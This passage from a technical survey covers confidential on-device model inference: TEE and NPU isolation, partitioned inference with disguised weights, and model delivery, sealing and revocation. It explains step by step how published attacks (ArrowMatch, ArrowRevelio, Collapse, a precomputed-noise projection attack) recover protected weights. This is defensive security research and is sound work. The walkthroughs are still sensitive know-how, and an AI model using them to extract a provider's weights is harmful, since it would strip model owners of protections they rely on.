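On a Rockchip board, the image-recognition model MobileNetV1 ran 2.01% slower in ASGARD than without protection. Interrupts are the main source of delay. They go to Android first and then to the virtual machine, and take 3.7 times as long to arrive as they would without protection. Models that often pass work between the NPU and the processor slow down the most. A small text generator, the Lite Transformer decoder, ran 33.88% slower at first. Moon and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 3.26% by reordering its calculations to group more of the processor's work together.

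It's unclear how well this would work for a large language model. ASGARD's test models took up tens of megabytes at most and ran in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. Reordering helps when a model has parallel branches, as Lite Transformer does, but Llama's layers mostly have to run one after another. On the other hand, each NPU job in a large model takes longer, so a fixed delay per interrupt matters less.

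Memory would be a bigger problem. Android pins the whole memory of a virtual machine that starts with an NPU, so the pages have to stay in place. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this would keep more than 8 GB from other apps while the virtual machine ran. Android could force the memory back, but the model would then have to stop. Unlike FlexServe, ASGARD has no mechanism for releasing part of a model.

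A manufacturer would also have to adapt the reset to each chip. On the Rockchip NPU, Moon and colleagues turned off the optional use of on-chip memory so that no weights could remain there. On Google's Pixel 6, the hypervisor would have to request the reset from the secure-world operating system, which would add code and delay.

### Attaching an accelerator to a realm

Moon and colleagues expect ASGARD's design to work with CCA if the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) takes over the hypervisor's role. The NPU would also need hardware support. According to *ACAI* (2023), a study of accelerators for CCA, an accelerator built into the main chip needs its own granule protection check, which uses the same tables as the processor's check.

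A separate graphics card has its own memory, which CCA's attestation does not cover. Forough and colleagues suggest combining a realm with a graphics processor that has its own TEE. This is an option for servers and perhaps some laptops, but not for most phones, because their accelerator is part of the main chip.

The public software is unfinished. TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes*, which document an open-source implementation of the RMM, list support for measuring a device, managing the keys that encrypt its connection, and attaching it through TDISP, a security protocol for PCI Express devices. In 2026 the project moved its main code to a beta of the RMM 2.0 specification. Mathew (2026) told developers that the device software still needed version 1, which the project does not expect anyone to use in production.

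Linux is at a similar stage. *coco/TSM* (Kumar K.V, 2026), a request for comments posted in March, contains patches for attaching devices to realms and is based on an alpha specification. *firmware* (Price, 2026), posted in July, provides a version 2.0 foundation for that work. By then, the main patches that let Linux host realms, *arm64*, were in their fifteenth version and still under review.

Much of this work concerns PCI Express devices, which are more common in servers than in phones. A phone maker would still need an NPU with a granule check and software to control it, so a provider planning a product now should not count on running a model on a phone's NPU from inside a realm.

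### Sparse models and encrypted loading

TZ-LLM's pipeline works best when a model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them at a time. TZ-LLM loads all the experts because it has no advance information about which ones the model will use. Wang and colleagues note that later requests may use the extra experts, so some of the extra loading would still be useful.

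Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, introduced in June 2026, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. The full model stays in flash, and the device loads only the weights it needs. Standard mixture-of-experts models select experts again for each token, but flash is too slow to supply new weights that often. Apple's model instead selects a set of experts after processing the prompt and changes it only periodically while generating output. A large share of the active weights belong to "shared experts", which the model always uses, so fewer weights have to be replaced when the set changes. Apple's other new on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them.

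Apple's announcement covers speed and memory, and does not describe hiding the weights from the operating system, which Apple also makes. Selective loading would greatly help a provider that wanted to protect a similar model on someone else's system. At 8 bits per parameter, all 20 billion parameters would take up 20 GB, which is more memory than TZ-LLM's board has, and would take 10 seconds to read at the board's flash speed. Four billion would take up 4 GB and would take about 2 seconds to read and half a second to decrypt. Apple does not give the model's precision, and fewer bits per parameter would reduce all these sizes and times.

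The engine could load the shared experts in a fixed order or keep them in memory, since every prompt needs them. It could load the others only after the model selected them. The provider would have to encrypt and check each expert separately, so the engine could open one without reading the whole file.

TZ-LLM's memory interface is poorly suited to replacing individual experts because it can release memory only from the end of a region, and an unwanted expert may be in the middle. The engine could overwrite that expert with a new one of the same size. But the kernel cannot read a file into memory that is already protected, so the new expert would have to pass through a separate buffer. FlexServe can release pages anywhere. Wu and colleagues say their design could manage memory expert by expert, though they have not built this.

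Changing experts partway through an answer would also require decrypting weights during generation. In FlexServe's tests, decryption on the main processor slowed prefill calculations by about 18%. Some phones have storage hardware that decrypts data as it arrives, which would avoid this slowdown. The test board lacked such hardware, but when Wu and colleagues emulated its effect, the time to first token fell by a further 16%.

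Selective loading could also reveal something about the user's prompt. TZ-LLM loads weights in the same order for every prompt, so the order reveals nothing about the text. If the engine loaded only the chosen experts, the kernel could see which parts of the file the engine read. An attacker could submit known prompts, record which experts each one needed, and compare those records with the experts loaded for another user's prompt to guess its subject. Loading some unneeded experts as decoys would make the guess harder, but would reduce the loading time saved by the sparse design.

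## Splitting the model between a TEE and an untrusted accelerator

TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD keep the whole model in protected memory, but each needs firmware or a hypervisor that can take control of the NPU from the kernel. On many devices, a provider has only a small TEE on the main processor and an accelerator that the operating system controls. Partitioned inference works on these devices by running part of the computation in the TEE and the rest on the accelerator, where the device owner can observe it.

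Zhou and colleagues sort a language model's operations into three kinds. Linear layers multiply the activations (the intermediate results for each token) by the weights, and they account for most of the arithmetic. Attention multiplies activations by one another and uses no weights. The remaining steps, such as normalisation, take little compute. Moving the linear layers to the accelerator would therefore save the TEE the most work, but those layers contain the weights that must stay secret.

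### Three places to cut

Early designs kept selected layers in the TEE. DarkneTZ (2020), for example, leaves the other layers' weights outside it in plaintext, so a thief can copy them immediately and try to replace the missing layers with ones from a public model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, add that such designs leave the accelerator underused.

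TEESlice (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) splits the model before training. The provider freezes a public model and trains only small additional slices on its private data. The slices run in the TEE, and anyone can already download the weights that stay outside it. This approach resembles the confidential adapters that Ozkan and Jeong propose. TEESlice doesn't help a provider that needs to keep its main model secret or has already fine-tuned all its weights.

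ShadowNet (2023) and most later schemes disguise all the large weight matrices and send them to the accelerator. ShadowNet reorders and rescales the filters of an image-recognition network, and the TEE corrects the accelerator's results and performs the nonlinear steps. SLIP (2024) instead splits each matrix, keeping on the secure side a small part that holds most of the model's value and sending the exposed side the part that needs most of the arithmetic.

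### Why the TEE cannot simply add random noise

Let *X* be the activations, with one row per token, and *W* a private weight matrix. The TEE applies a secret transformation *O* and releases *O*(*W*). The accelerator returns *X*·*O*(*W*), and the TEE applies a correction *R* that gives the true result:

$$R\big(X \cdot O(W)\big) = XW$$

The correction has to cost the TEE much less than computing *XW*, or there is no reason to involve the accelerator.

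The most secure disguise, adding an independent random number to every weight, saves the TEE no work. The accelerator sees *W* + *M*, so the TEE has to subtract *XM* from the result. *M* is as large as *W* and has no structure that would simplify the multiplication, so computing *XM* takes as long as computing *XW*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token. The TEE also cannot compute *XM* in advance, because *X* depends on the prompt.

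Practical schemes therefore use secrets with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes use only four kinds of disguise. *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns, and each column produces one output of the layer.

| Disguise | What the TEE does to *W* | Correction per token | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Puts the columns in a secret order | Moves *n* results back, with no arithmetic | Every column, unchanged |
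| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | *n* divisions | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Adds secret numbers to a few weights | One multiplication per altered weight | All the other weights |
| Low-rank mask | Adds to each column a secret mixture of *r* shared directions | About 2*rn* multiplications | The part of each column outside those *r* directions |

TransLinkGuard uses permutations, while Soter and TSQP use scaling. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights with a sparse mask, and LoRO uses a low-rank mask. ArrowCloak combines permutation, scaling and a low-rank mask.

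### A worked example with three columns

Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. The table shows a tiny three-column public matrix, the private version, and two disguised versions.

| Column | Public | Private | Scaled | Scaled and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 3) | (2.1, 0, 3) | (4.2, 0, 6) | (4.2, 0, −4) |
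| 2 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −0.9) | (0, 1, −0.45) | (0, 1, 1.55) |
| 3 | (−2, −2, 0) | (−2.1, −2, −0.1) | (−6.3, −6, −0.3) | (−6.3, −6, 17.7) |

The TEE multiplies the private columns by 2, 0.5 and 3, then shuffles them. The attacker sees the scaled columns in an unknown order and wants to know which is which.

Cosine similarity measures whether two columns point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Scaling changes a column's length but not its direction, and shuffling changes only its position. Each scaled column therefore has a similarity of at least 0.999 with its own public column and below −0.3 with the other two, so the attacker can easily match all three.

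Wang, Dong and colleagues turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch in *Game of Arrows* (2025). After matching the columns, ArrowMatch estimates their lengths using a small set of the model's own answers. The attack worked against five widely used schemes. The *SoK* survey by Huang and colleagues classifies it as an attack by an execution-level adversary, because the attacker has to observe the weights the TEE releases.

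The same paper proposed ArrowCloak as a defence. Before shuffling, the TEE adds a different amount of one shared mask to each column:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Here *w* is a private column, *p* is its scale, and *q* is the secret amount of the mask *v* used for that column. ArrowCloak computes *v* as a sum of private columns weighted by secret coefficients. In the example, *v* is the plain sum of the three private columns, (0, 0, 2), and the values of *q* are −5, 1 and 9.

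The correction takes little compute because every column uses the same *v*. For the input (1, 1, 1), the accelerator returns 0.2 for column 1. The TEE multiplies the input by *v* once and gets 2. It then subtracts −5 × 2 from 0.2 and divides by the scale of 2 to get 5.1, the same result as the private column would give. The other two columns reuse the product of the input and *v*.

The mask defeats direct matching. Column 1 is now most similar to public column 2, and columns 2 and 3 are both most similar to public column 1. But the mask affects only the third coordinate. If the attacker deletes that coordinate from every column, the masked columns become (4.2, 0), (0, 1) and (−6.3, −6), and the public ones become (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). Each masked column again matches its own public column, with a similarity of more than 0.999. Deleting the coordinate is an example of projection, which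 removes everything along a chosen direction. Projection works against a mask in any direction that the attacker can find.

### Precomputed noise on the activations

Saini and colleagues used projection against a different secret in February 2026. ArrowCloak disguises only the weights and sends the activations to the accelerator undisguised. Activations come from the prompt and may reveal it, so an agent provider would want to hide them too. TransLinkGuard hides some activations because the TEE puts them into a secret order at one point in each layer, and anyone who saw them before and after the reordering would learn that order.

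The TEE therefore adds random noise *m* to the activation before reordering it. The accelerator multiplies the result by the layer's weights, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, *mW*. The TEE could compute *mW* ahead of time because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but using fresh noise still requires a full multiplication for every activation. Using fresh noise, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token for a 128-token prompt on an Intel server.

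A shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds. The TEE prepares a fixed set of noise vectors, ten in this test, and stores the effect of each. During inference, it combines the vectors using new random coefficients and combines their stored effects using the same coefficients. For one layer, this takes 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70 and uses 0.7 MB of memory instead of 224.

The mixtures look random, but they all lie in the same ten dimensions of a space with 14,336. The attacker exploits this in four steps:

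1. The attacker sends the TEE an activation made up entirely of zeros, slightly more than ten times. The TEE returns pure noise.
2. From these samples the attacker works out the ten dimensions and builds a projection that removes them.
3. The attacker sends an activation with a single 1 in the first position. After projection, the answer shows where the secret order puts that position.
4. The attacker repeats this for every other position.

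Recovering one layer took about 6.2 minutes, so all 32 would take a little over three hours. The stolen copy scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. The attack works without a public base model because it solves for the secret order exactly. Adding noise vectors only slows the attack, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56. Picking a random subset of the vectors each time doesn't stop the attack either.

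Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard with the shortcut added. They argue that any scheme of this type needs such a shortcut to run a large model at a usable speed, and the 187-second figure supports their argument. Their attacker also breaks the protocol by sending made-up activations, so a threat model that assumes an honest-but-curious owner would exclude this attack.

Soter and TSQP try to catch dishonest owners by mixing test inputs with known answers into the real inputs. But Soter also makes its tests from a fixed set of ten. Saini and colleagues recovered the space the tests occupy, which lets an attacker answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

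### ArrowRevelio

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) applied projection to ArrowCloak's weights. Its attack, ArrowRevelio, needs only the disguised weights and the public base model, and works without querying the private model.

The attacker first has to find the mask's direction. All the masks in a layer lie along one line, so the disguised columns vary far more along that line than along any other. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds this direction of greatest variation. A good estimate needs more than three columns, and a layer of BERT, an older language model, has at least 768. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

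ArrowRevelio then projects the mask away and matches every disguised column to a public one, using each public column exactly once. Finally, it estimates each column's scale and amount of mask and undoes both. It keeps the rest of the disguised column rather than copying the public one, so most of the private fine-tuning survives.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Accuracy of private model | Accuracy of stolen copy | Same answer |
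|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, image classification | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack matched 99.92 to 100% of the columns across all six models, including one for medical images and two image generators. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT. The copied image generators were less exact. In the emoji examples, they kept the main subject but changed accessories and backgrounds.

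ArrowCloak is unlikely to be more secure on the language models on current phones, which are far larger than GPT-2, because Liu and colleagues predict from their analysis that the mask stands out more clearly in wider layers.

### Why the Learning with Errors argument failed

ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem behind much modern cryptography. In LWE, someone picks a secret *s*, a uniformly random matrix *A* and small independent errors *e*, and publishes *A* and

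$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

Cryptographers believe that nobody can find *s* efficiently for suitable choices of the numbers.

ArrowCloak's designers rearranged their own equation into a similar shape:

$$W_{\text{public}} = W_{\text{disguised}}\,T + (W_{\text{public}} - W_{\text{private}})$$

The public weights correspond to *b* and the disguised weights to *A*. The secret is *T*, which undoes the disguise, and the errors are the changes made by fine-tuning.

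But easy problems can also be written in the form of LWE. If *A* were the identity matrix, for example, *b* would be the secret plus a small error. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, the designers would have had to prove that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers showed only that ArrowCloak can be written in LWE's notation.

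LWE also requires a uniformly random *A* and independent errors, but ArrowCloak derives both from the private weights. The conversion to whole numbers is inconsistent, because it multiplies one side of the equation by a scaling factor twice and the other side only once.

The designers had checked that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. In BERT, all 73 protected layers passed this check, but ArrowRevelio still matched every column. The check did not reveal the weakness because it tests each change separately, while the attack exploits what all the columns have in common.

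Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had published another objection on 31 July 2026, in an appendix to their paper on the MOSAIC system. They observed that the equation gives distinguishable results if fresh random noise replaces the fine-tuning changes. This undermines the argument but does not recover any weights. ArrowCloak's designers do not appear to have replied publicly to either paper.

### Adding more mask directions

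An obvious repair is to use many mask directions instead of one. In the worked example, the attacker would estimate a scale of 3.075 from the masked column 3 and reconstruct the column as about (−2.05, −1.95, 0), whereas the true column is (−2.1, −2, −0.1). The reconstruction loses the private change in the third coordinate because the attacker cannot tell it apart from the mask. More mask directions could help because the reconstruction would lose more of the private information in this way.

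Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, using 768-dimensional columns. They compared the TEE's correction work with the work it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Columns matched | Stolen copy gives the same answer | TEE work, compared with no outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
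| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The sentiment task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than random guessing. But the provider gets that level of protection only when the TEE does as much work as it would without the accelerator.

A wider model has the same problem. For a square matrix with *n* columns, the correction takes about 2*rn* multiplications per token and the full calculation takes *n*². The ratio is 2*r*/*n*, so hiding half of the dimensions (*r* = *n*/2) eliminates the saving at any width. These figures count operations, not running time, and a TEE may run some operations faster than others.

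### Collapse and the trouble with changing keys

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues attacked all four disguises together. They first proved that any combination of them reduces to one form:

$$O(W) = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

*S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the permutation. The proof repeatedly merges neighbouring disguises. For example, two permutations in a row make another permutation, and two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. A provider who stacks more of these disguises therefore ends up with a disguise of the same form.

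Several schemes change their secret numbers every few rounds so that an attacker cannot collect evidence about one key. These changes help Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues. In the worked example, projection removed the third coordinate from what the attacker could see. If the TEE later used a mask along the first axis instead, the attacker could read the third coordinate from the new disguised columns and combine both sets.

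The attacker must first match the columns of one set to those of another. Collapse takes 32 columns from each of two sets and measures how many dimensions they span together. With two mask directions in each set, they span 36 dimensions if both groups come from the same 32 private columns. Each column that the groups don't share adds a dimension. By swapping columns and measuring again, the attacker matches all the columns in the matrix. With four such sets, Collapse can separate the low-rank masks from the weights.

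In the last stage, the attacker uses the public base model to restore the original order and scales, and to find the entries that the sparse mask altered. The attacker then fine-tunes the result on a small amount of labelled data.

Zhou and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, running each combination of model, task and defence once. Copies stolen from models protected by ArrowCloak averaged 90.33% accuracy. An attacker who started with the unprotected private model reached 91.11%, while one who fine-tuned only the public model on the same data reached 62.51%. None of the other five defences beat ArrowCloak by more than half a percentage point.

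A provider could stop Collapse from comparing sets by never changing the key, but ArrowRevelio needs only one set. Masks of very high rank might also help, because Collapse as published works only when the mask's rank is at most a quarter of the column's dimensions, which is 192 for BERT. But at a rank of 256, the TEE already does half of the original work, and ArrowRevelio still copies about three quarters of the answers.

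### Mixing the columns

All four disguises leave each exposed column tied to a single private one. Zhou and colleagues propose two stronger disguises to break this tie. One makes each exposed column a mixture of two private columns. The other also mixes the rows and applies a matching change to the activations:

$$X \rightarrow XM_1, \qquad W \rightarrow M_1^{-1}(W + L + S)M_2$$

The accelerator multiplies these two, so *M*₁ cancels out, and the TEE removes *M*₂ from the result. Both mixing matrices and their inverses are mostly zeros, so the correction takes little computation.

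Against this defence, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as fine-tuning the public model alone. For one image model, the copy reached only 53.40%. An attacker could still get 68.44% by ignoring the disguised weights and using the public model, so the copy's lower accuracy doesn't mean extra protection.

The test provides little evidence about how the defence would fare against a determined attacker, because Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse unchanged, although it relies on column directions that the new defence was built to destroy. They leave adapted attacks to future work. If a scheme mixed only pairs of columns, an attacker could check every pair of public columns, and a layer with 768 columns has fewer than 295,000 pairs. Mixing the rows blocks this check, but a cleverer one may exist. Zhou and colleagues doubt an older scheme, GroupCover, for a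 similar reason. It chooses which columns to mix by how close they are to one another, so an attacker may be able to infer the groups from the public model.

The speed of these schemes is also less certain than the operation counts suggest. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new defence and 923 with ArrowCloak. Of the 903 milliseconds, the graphics processor worked for about 5, moving data took 312, and correcting the results inside the TEE took 447. The prototype ran Python in the TEE and sent data through sockets, so a product would be faster, particularly on a phone, where the NPU shares the processor's memory. But Zhou and colleagues give no time for running the block entirely inside the TEE, so their figures don't show whether outsourcing saved time.

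*Amulet* (2025) tries to avoid most of these transfers. Its TEE disguises the whole network, including the attention blocks and nonlinear steps, so that inference can run in ordinary memory with a graphics processor. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it, so their results don't show whether it resists their attacks.

### MOSAIC

MOSAIC again uses masks with a cryptographic foundation. According to a post on zkSecurity's news site, it outsources the matrix multiplications of models with about 70 billion parameters, and its security is based on LWE and a related problem, learning parity with noise. MOSAIC matched ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, according to the post. But its outputs contain some noise, and one benchmark doesn't show how the errors build up over long answers.

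The best public measurements of MOSAIC come from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing system. It reports a test on four H200 server processors, one trusted and three untrusted. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, roughly 24 times the memory of a 12 GB phone. Each generated token took 479 milliseconds on the untrusted processors and 43 milliseconds on the trusted one.

With a single untrusted processor, Maverick generated text 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC. The comparison somewhat favours Maverick, because its times exclude preparing the masks and MOSAIC's include it. The two systems also offer different guarantees, so a provider cannot simply replace one with the other. Both used a trusted graphics processor in this test, which phones lack and which partitioned inference was meant to make unnecessary.

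### When there is no public base model

Most of these attacks depend on a public relative of the private model.

| Attack | Public base model | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Needed | A small set of the model's answers |
| Precomputed noise | Not needed | The ability to send chosen activations to the TEE |
| ArrowRevelio | Needed | Nothing |
| Collapse | Needed for the last stage | At least four differently disguised sets, and a small amount of labelled data |

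ArrowRevelio needs the base model that the protected model was derived from. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-2 using a model of the same architecture that someone else had trained from scratch. It matched 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the level of guessing. With the true base model, it matched every column.

An attacker can find the right base model by testing candidates. For each candidate, Liu and colleagues measured how clearly the best match for each column beat the second-best. The true base scored 0.805 and the unrelated model 0.009. Keeping the base model's name secret is therefore no defence if that model is on a public website.

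A provider that trains its own model and never publishes a version of it is less exposed, but nobody has shown that these disguises protect the model. The first two stages of Collapse compare disguised sets only with one another, so in principle they would still remove the low-rank masks. The attacker would be left with columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales, and Zhou and colleagues did not test how useful those columns are. The attack on precomputed noise would work as before. If one release leaks, it could also serve as the base model for an attack on the next.

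## Delivering, sealing, updating and revoking the assets

A protected environment contains no secrets when it first starts, so the provider has to get the weights or agent code into it without the operating system reading them. The provider also has to make them available again after a restart, replace them with newer versions, and stop sending them to phones it no longer trusts.

### From power-on to revocation

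The order of the steps matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. For a protected virtual machine or a realm, the order is:

1. The phone checks its own startup software. vivo, a Chinese phone maker, describes how code fixed in the chip checks the next program before running it, and how each program then checks the one after it. If the phone skipped a check, an attacker could install a modified hypervisor or secure-world system that copies out whatever it protects.
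2. The operating system loads a public image, which contains the inference engine but no secrets. Trusted firmware then locks the image's memory. If the kernel could still write there, it could add code that leaks the assets later.
3. The firmware measures the image to get its fingerprint. Without the fingerprint, the assets' owner could not tell the real program from a modified copy.
4. The environment attests to the owner. Its signed report contains the fingerprint, the firmware versions and a random number that the owner has just chosen. The owner's verifier checks all three and the signature. If it ignored the signature, a program on a laptop could pose as a phone. If it ignored the random number, an attacker could replay a report from before they compromised the phone.
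5. The two sides open an encrypted channel that ends inside protected memory. The environment generates a key pair there and puts the public key in its report, and the owner checks that the connection uses the same key. Otherwise Android could pass on a genuine report and receive the assets itself.
6. The owner sends the weights or agent code, and the environment checks the owner's signature on them. Without this check, an attacker could substitute an agent with different spending limits.
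7. The environment seals the assets and stores them in flash. Before the hardware or firmware supplies the sealing key, it checks which program is asking. If every program got the same key, a rival's program on the same phone could open the file.
8. After a restart, the phone repeats steps 1 to 3, and the environment obtains the sealing key and opens the file. It checks that nobody has altered the file and that the version is current. If it looked only for alterations, an attacker could restore an old file that was once genuine.
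9. When an update arrives, the environment checks its signature and version number. If it accepted any signed file, an attacker could present an old release with a known flaw as an update. The environment should also test the new version before it rules out the old one, or a flat battery could leave the phone with no model it can open.
10. To revoke a phone or an image, the owner adds it to a list that its key server checks before releasing any key. Without the list, a thief could use one compromised phone to collect every new model.

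TrustZone systems often use a signature in place of steps 2 and 3. OP-TEE checks a 2048-bit RSA signature on each trusted application and does not run any that fail, as VanNostrand and colleagues explain. This check blocks modified programs but does not let a remote provider verify which program is running.

Attestation and sealing need different keys. The attestation key signs reports that outsiders can check, while the sealing key only has to work on one phone. vivo derives storage keys from a hardware key fixed in the chip and usable only by the encryption engine. For identity, it installs a device certificate at the factory and generates the matching private key inside the TEE. But according to vivo's footnotes, some of its phone models lack a hardware encryption engine and some lack a device certificate, so a provider has to check each phone model it wants to support.

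### Three designs for delivering a model

Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020) built an early version of this procedure, *Offline Model Guard* (OMG). OMG runs the model in an enclave, a small protected program outside the secure world. It relies on SANCTUARY, a research system that takes one processor core away from Android and uses TrustZone's address space controller to reserve the enclave's memory for that core.

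The enclave sends the model's vendor a signed report that includes the enclave's public key. The vendor uses that key and a nonce, a number it uses only once, to derive an encryption key for this enclave and this version of the model. It encrypts the whole model with this derived key, and the enclave keeps the encrypted file in ordinary flash. The vendor sends the decryption key separately each time the enclave starts and can withhold it if the user's licence has expired. Each new version has a new nonce, so the current key cannot open an old file.

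The derivation must also use a secret, because a public key is not secret. The vendor could keep the nonce secret or add a secret of its own, but Bayerl and colleagues do not specify which.

In a test of OMG, a 49 kB model that recognises spoken words processed 100 one-second recordings in 387 milliseconds with protection and 379 without. This shows that the enclave barely slows down the processor, but a test with such a small model doesn't show how protection affects loading several gigabytes.

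TZ-LLM keeps the decryption key on the phone. The model key *K* encrypts the weights *W*, and a hardware-protected key for the TEE encrypts the model key:

$$C = E_K(W), \qquad c = E_{K_{\text{TEE}}}(K)$$

The phone's flash storage holds *C* and *c*, but a thief who copies it can use neither. Only the secure-world operating system can decrypt *c* to recover the key *K*, which it gives only to the inference program and not to other trusted applications. Wang and colleagues do not describe how the model first reaches the phone, how the provider attests the phone, or how the TEE would recognise an old version.

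In AgenTEE, each company's realm starts from a public image and opens a TLS connection, the kind that secure websites use, to the company. The realm presents an attestation token signed by the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). The company checks this token and decides for itself whether to trust the realm before sending the model, prompt or agent code over the same connection.

| | OMG | TZ-LLM | AgenTEE |
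|---|---|---|---|
| Where the decryption key comes from at startup | The vendor sends it | The TEE decrypts a copy stored on the phone | The owner sends the assets themselves over TLS |
| Restart without a network | Fails | Works | Fails, unless the realm has sealed its assets |
| How the provider cuts off a phone | Withholds the key at the next start | Needs an added licence check | Refuses to send the assets at the next launch |
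| What stops an old version | The vendor releases only the current key | Needs an added version check | The owner sends only the current version |

### Restarting without a network

"Offline" in OMG's name refers to inference. Between questions, the enclave can return its processor core to Android while its memory stays locked, so it can keep answering offline for as long as it stays in memory. After a restart, the enclave needs the vendor's key again, so a user without a network connection can't use the model until they reconnect.

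AgenTEE's launch sequence is also slow for large models. Sending 4 GB after every restart would take more than five minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A realm could avoid this by keeping an encrypted file in flash and requesting only the key, as OMG does, but it would still need a connection at startup.

To restart offline, the realm needs a sealing key that the phone can reproduce. Version 1.0 of the RMM specification gives realms commands for obtaining attestation tokens and for reading and extending measurements, but none for obtaining a sealing key. It is unclear whether the version 2.0 beta adds one. The attestation token can't serve as the key because the realm shows it to outsiders. A manufacturer could let the secure world store a key for the realm, but the provider would then have to trust the secure world, which CCA was supposed to make unnecessary. Until a manufacturer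 documents a persistent sealing key for realms, a provider should assume that a CCA device needs a network connection after each restart.

### A 4 GB model on a million phones

Four gigabytes is a realistic model size, since two of the models tested in TZ-LLM, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3.8B, take up 3.3 and 3.7 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Sending a 4 GB file to a million phones transfers 4 petabytes, regardless of how the provider encrypts it.

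A provider could feasibly encrypt the whole file separately for each phone, as OMG does. TZ-LLM's board decrypts 8 GB in 0.9 seconds. If it encrypts equally fast, it would take 0.45 seconds to encrypt a 4 GB file and 5.2 days to encrypt a million copies. A hundred such processors would finish in 75 minutes.

Distribution is harder because every file is different. Content delivery networks store popular files on servers near users, but this doesn't help if each file has only one user. The provider's own servers would have to send all 4 petabytes, at an average of 53 gigabits per second to finish within a week.

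The alternative is to encrypt the file once, with a random content key, and then encrypt ("wrap") only that key for each phone. A wrapped key with a version number and a signature might take up 256 bytes, so a million phones would need 256 MB in total.

| | Whole file encrypted for each phone | One encrypted file with wrapped keys |
|---|---|---|
| Data the provider encrypts | 4 PB | 4 GB, plus a million short keys |
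| Time to encrypt the model on one processor | 5.2 days | 0.45 seconds |
| Data the phones download | 4 PB | 4 PB, plus 256 MB |
| Can a delivery network store and share the file? | No | Yes |
| What one leaked file key opens | One phone's file | Every copy of that version |

Separate encryption is much less safe than it looks in the last row. Under either scheme, a thief who gets inside one protected environment can publish the decrypted model. A shared content key makes the stolen model easier to spread, because the thief can publish just the 32-byte key and anyone who has the encrypted file can open it. Reusing that key across versions would be far worse, because the thief could then open future versions too, so each version needs its own content key.

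Wrapped keys are the better choice for a language model. Agent code is small enough for either method. One copy of a 1 MB agent for each of a million phones totals 1 TB, and OMG's 49 kB model would total 49 GB.

### Licence periods and old versions

A sealed key with no expiry date works indefinitely, but the provider cannot revoke a phone that never reconnects. The provider can limit this problem by sealing an expiry date with the key. With a 30-day licence, a phone that the provider revokes today can keep running the model for up to 30 days. Shorter periods add little load to the provider's server. If a million phones renewed every day, the server would receive about 12 requests per second. The provider can therefore base the period on how long its customers go without a connection.

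The expiry date is useful only if the owner cannot set the clock back, and Android controls the ordinary clock. The protected environment can store the latest time it received from the provider and reject anything earlier. But after an offline restart, it cannot determine how long the phone was off. A phone without a protected clock could instead limit the number of restarts or answers.

An attacker can get around such a limit by copying the flash storage and restoring it later, which also restores the old count. The same method can bring back an old model. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data is genuine. The TEE needs a hardware counter that only goes up. Many phone storage chips have a replay-protected memory block, a small area that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them. The TEE can store the lowest acceptable version number there and compare each file's version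 with it.

Firmware updates create a similar problem for the sealing key. If the key depends on the exact firmware version, an update makes the sealed file unreadable. The phone can keep the 4 GB file, but it has to attest again and get a new wrapped key. If the key does not depend on the firmware, an attacker can install an old version with a known vulnerability and unseal the file. A better design lets newer firmware derive the keys of older versions but not the other way round. Updates then work offline, and a phone that goes back to old firmware loses access to anything that newer firmware sealed.

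The provider should still ask for a fresh attestation after an important security fix. A phone that hasn't installed the fix can keep its existing model until the licence ends, but it shouldn't receive a new one.

### Who runs the verifier

The verifier needs a list of acceptable firmware, which the phone maker knows, and a list of acceptable images, which the model provider knows.

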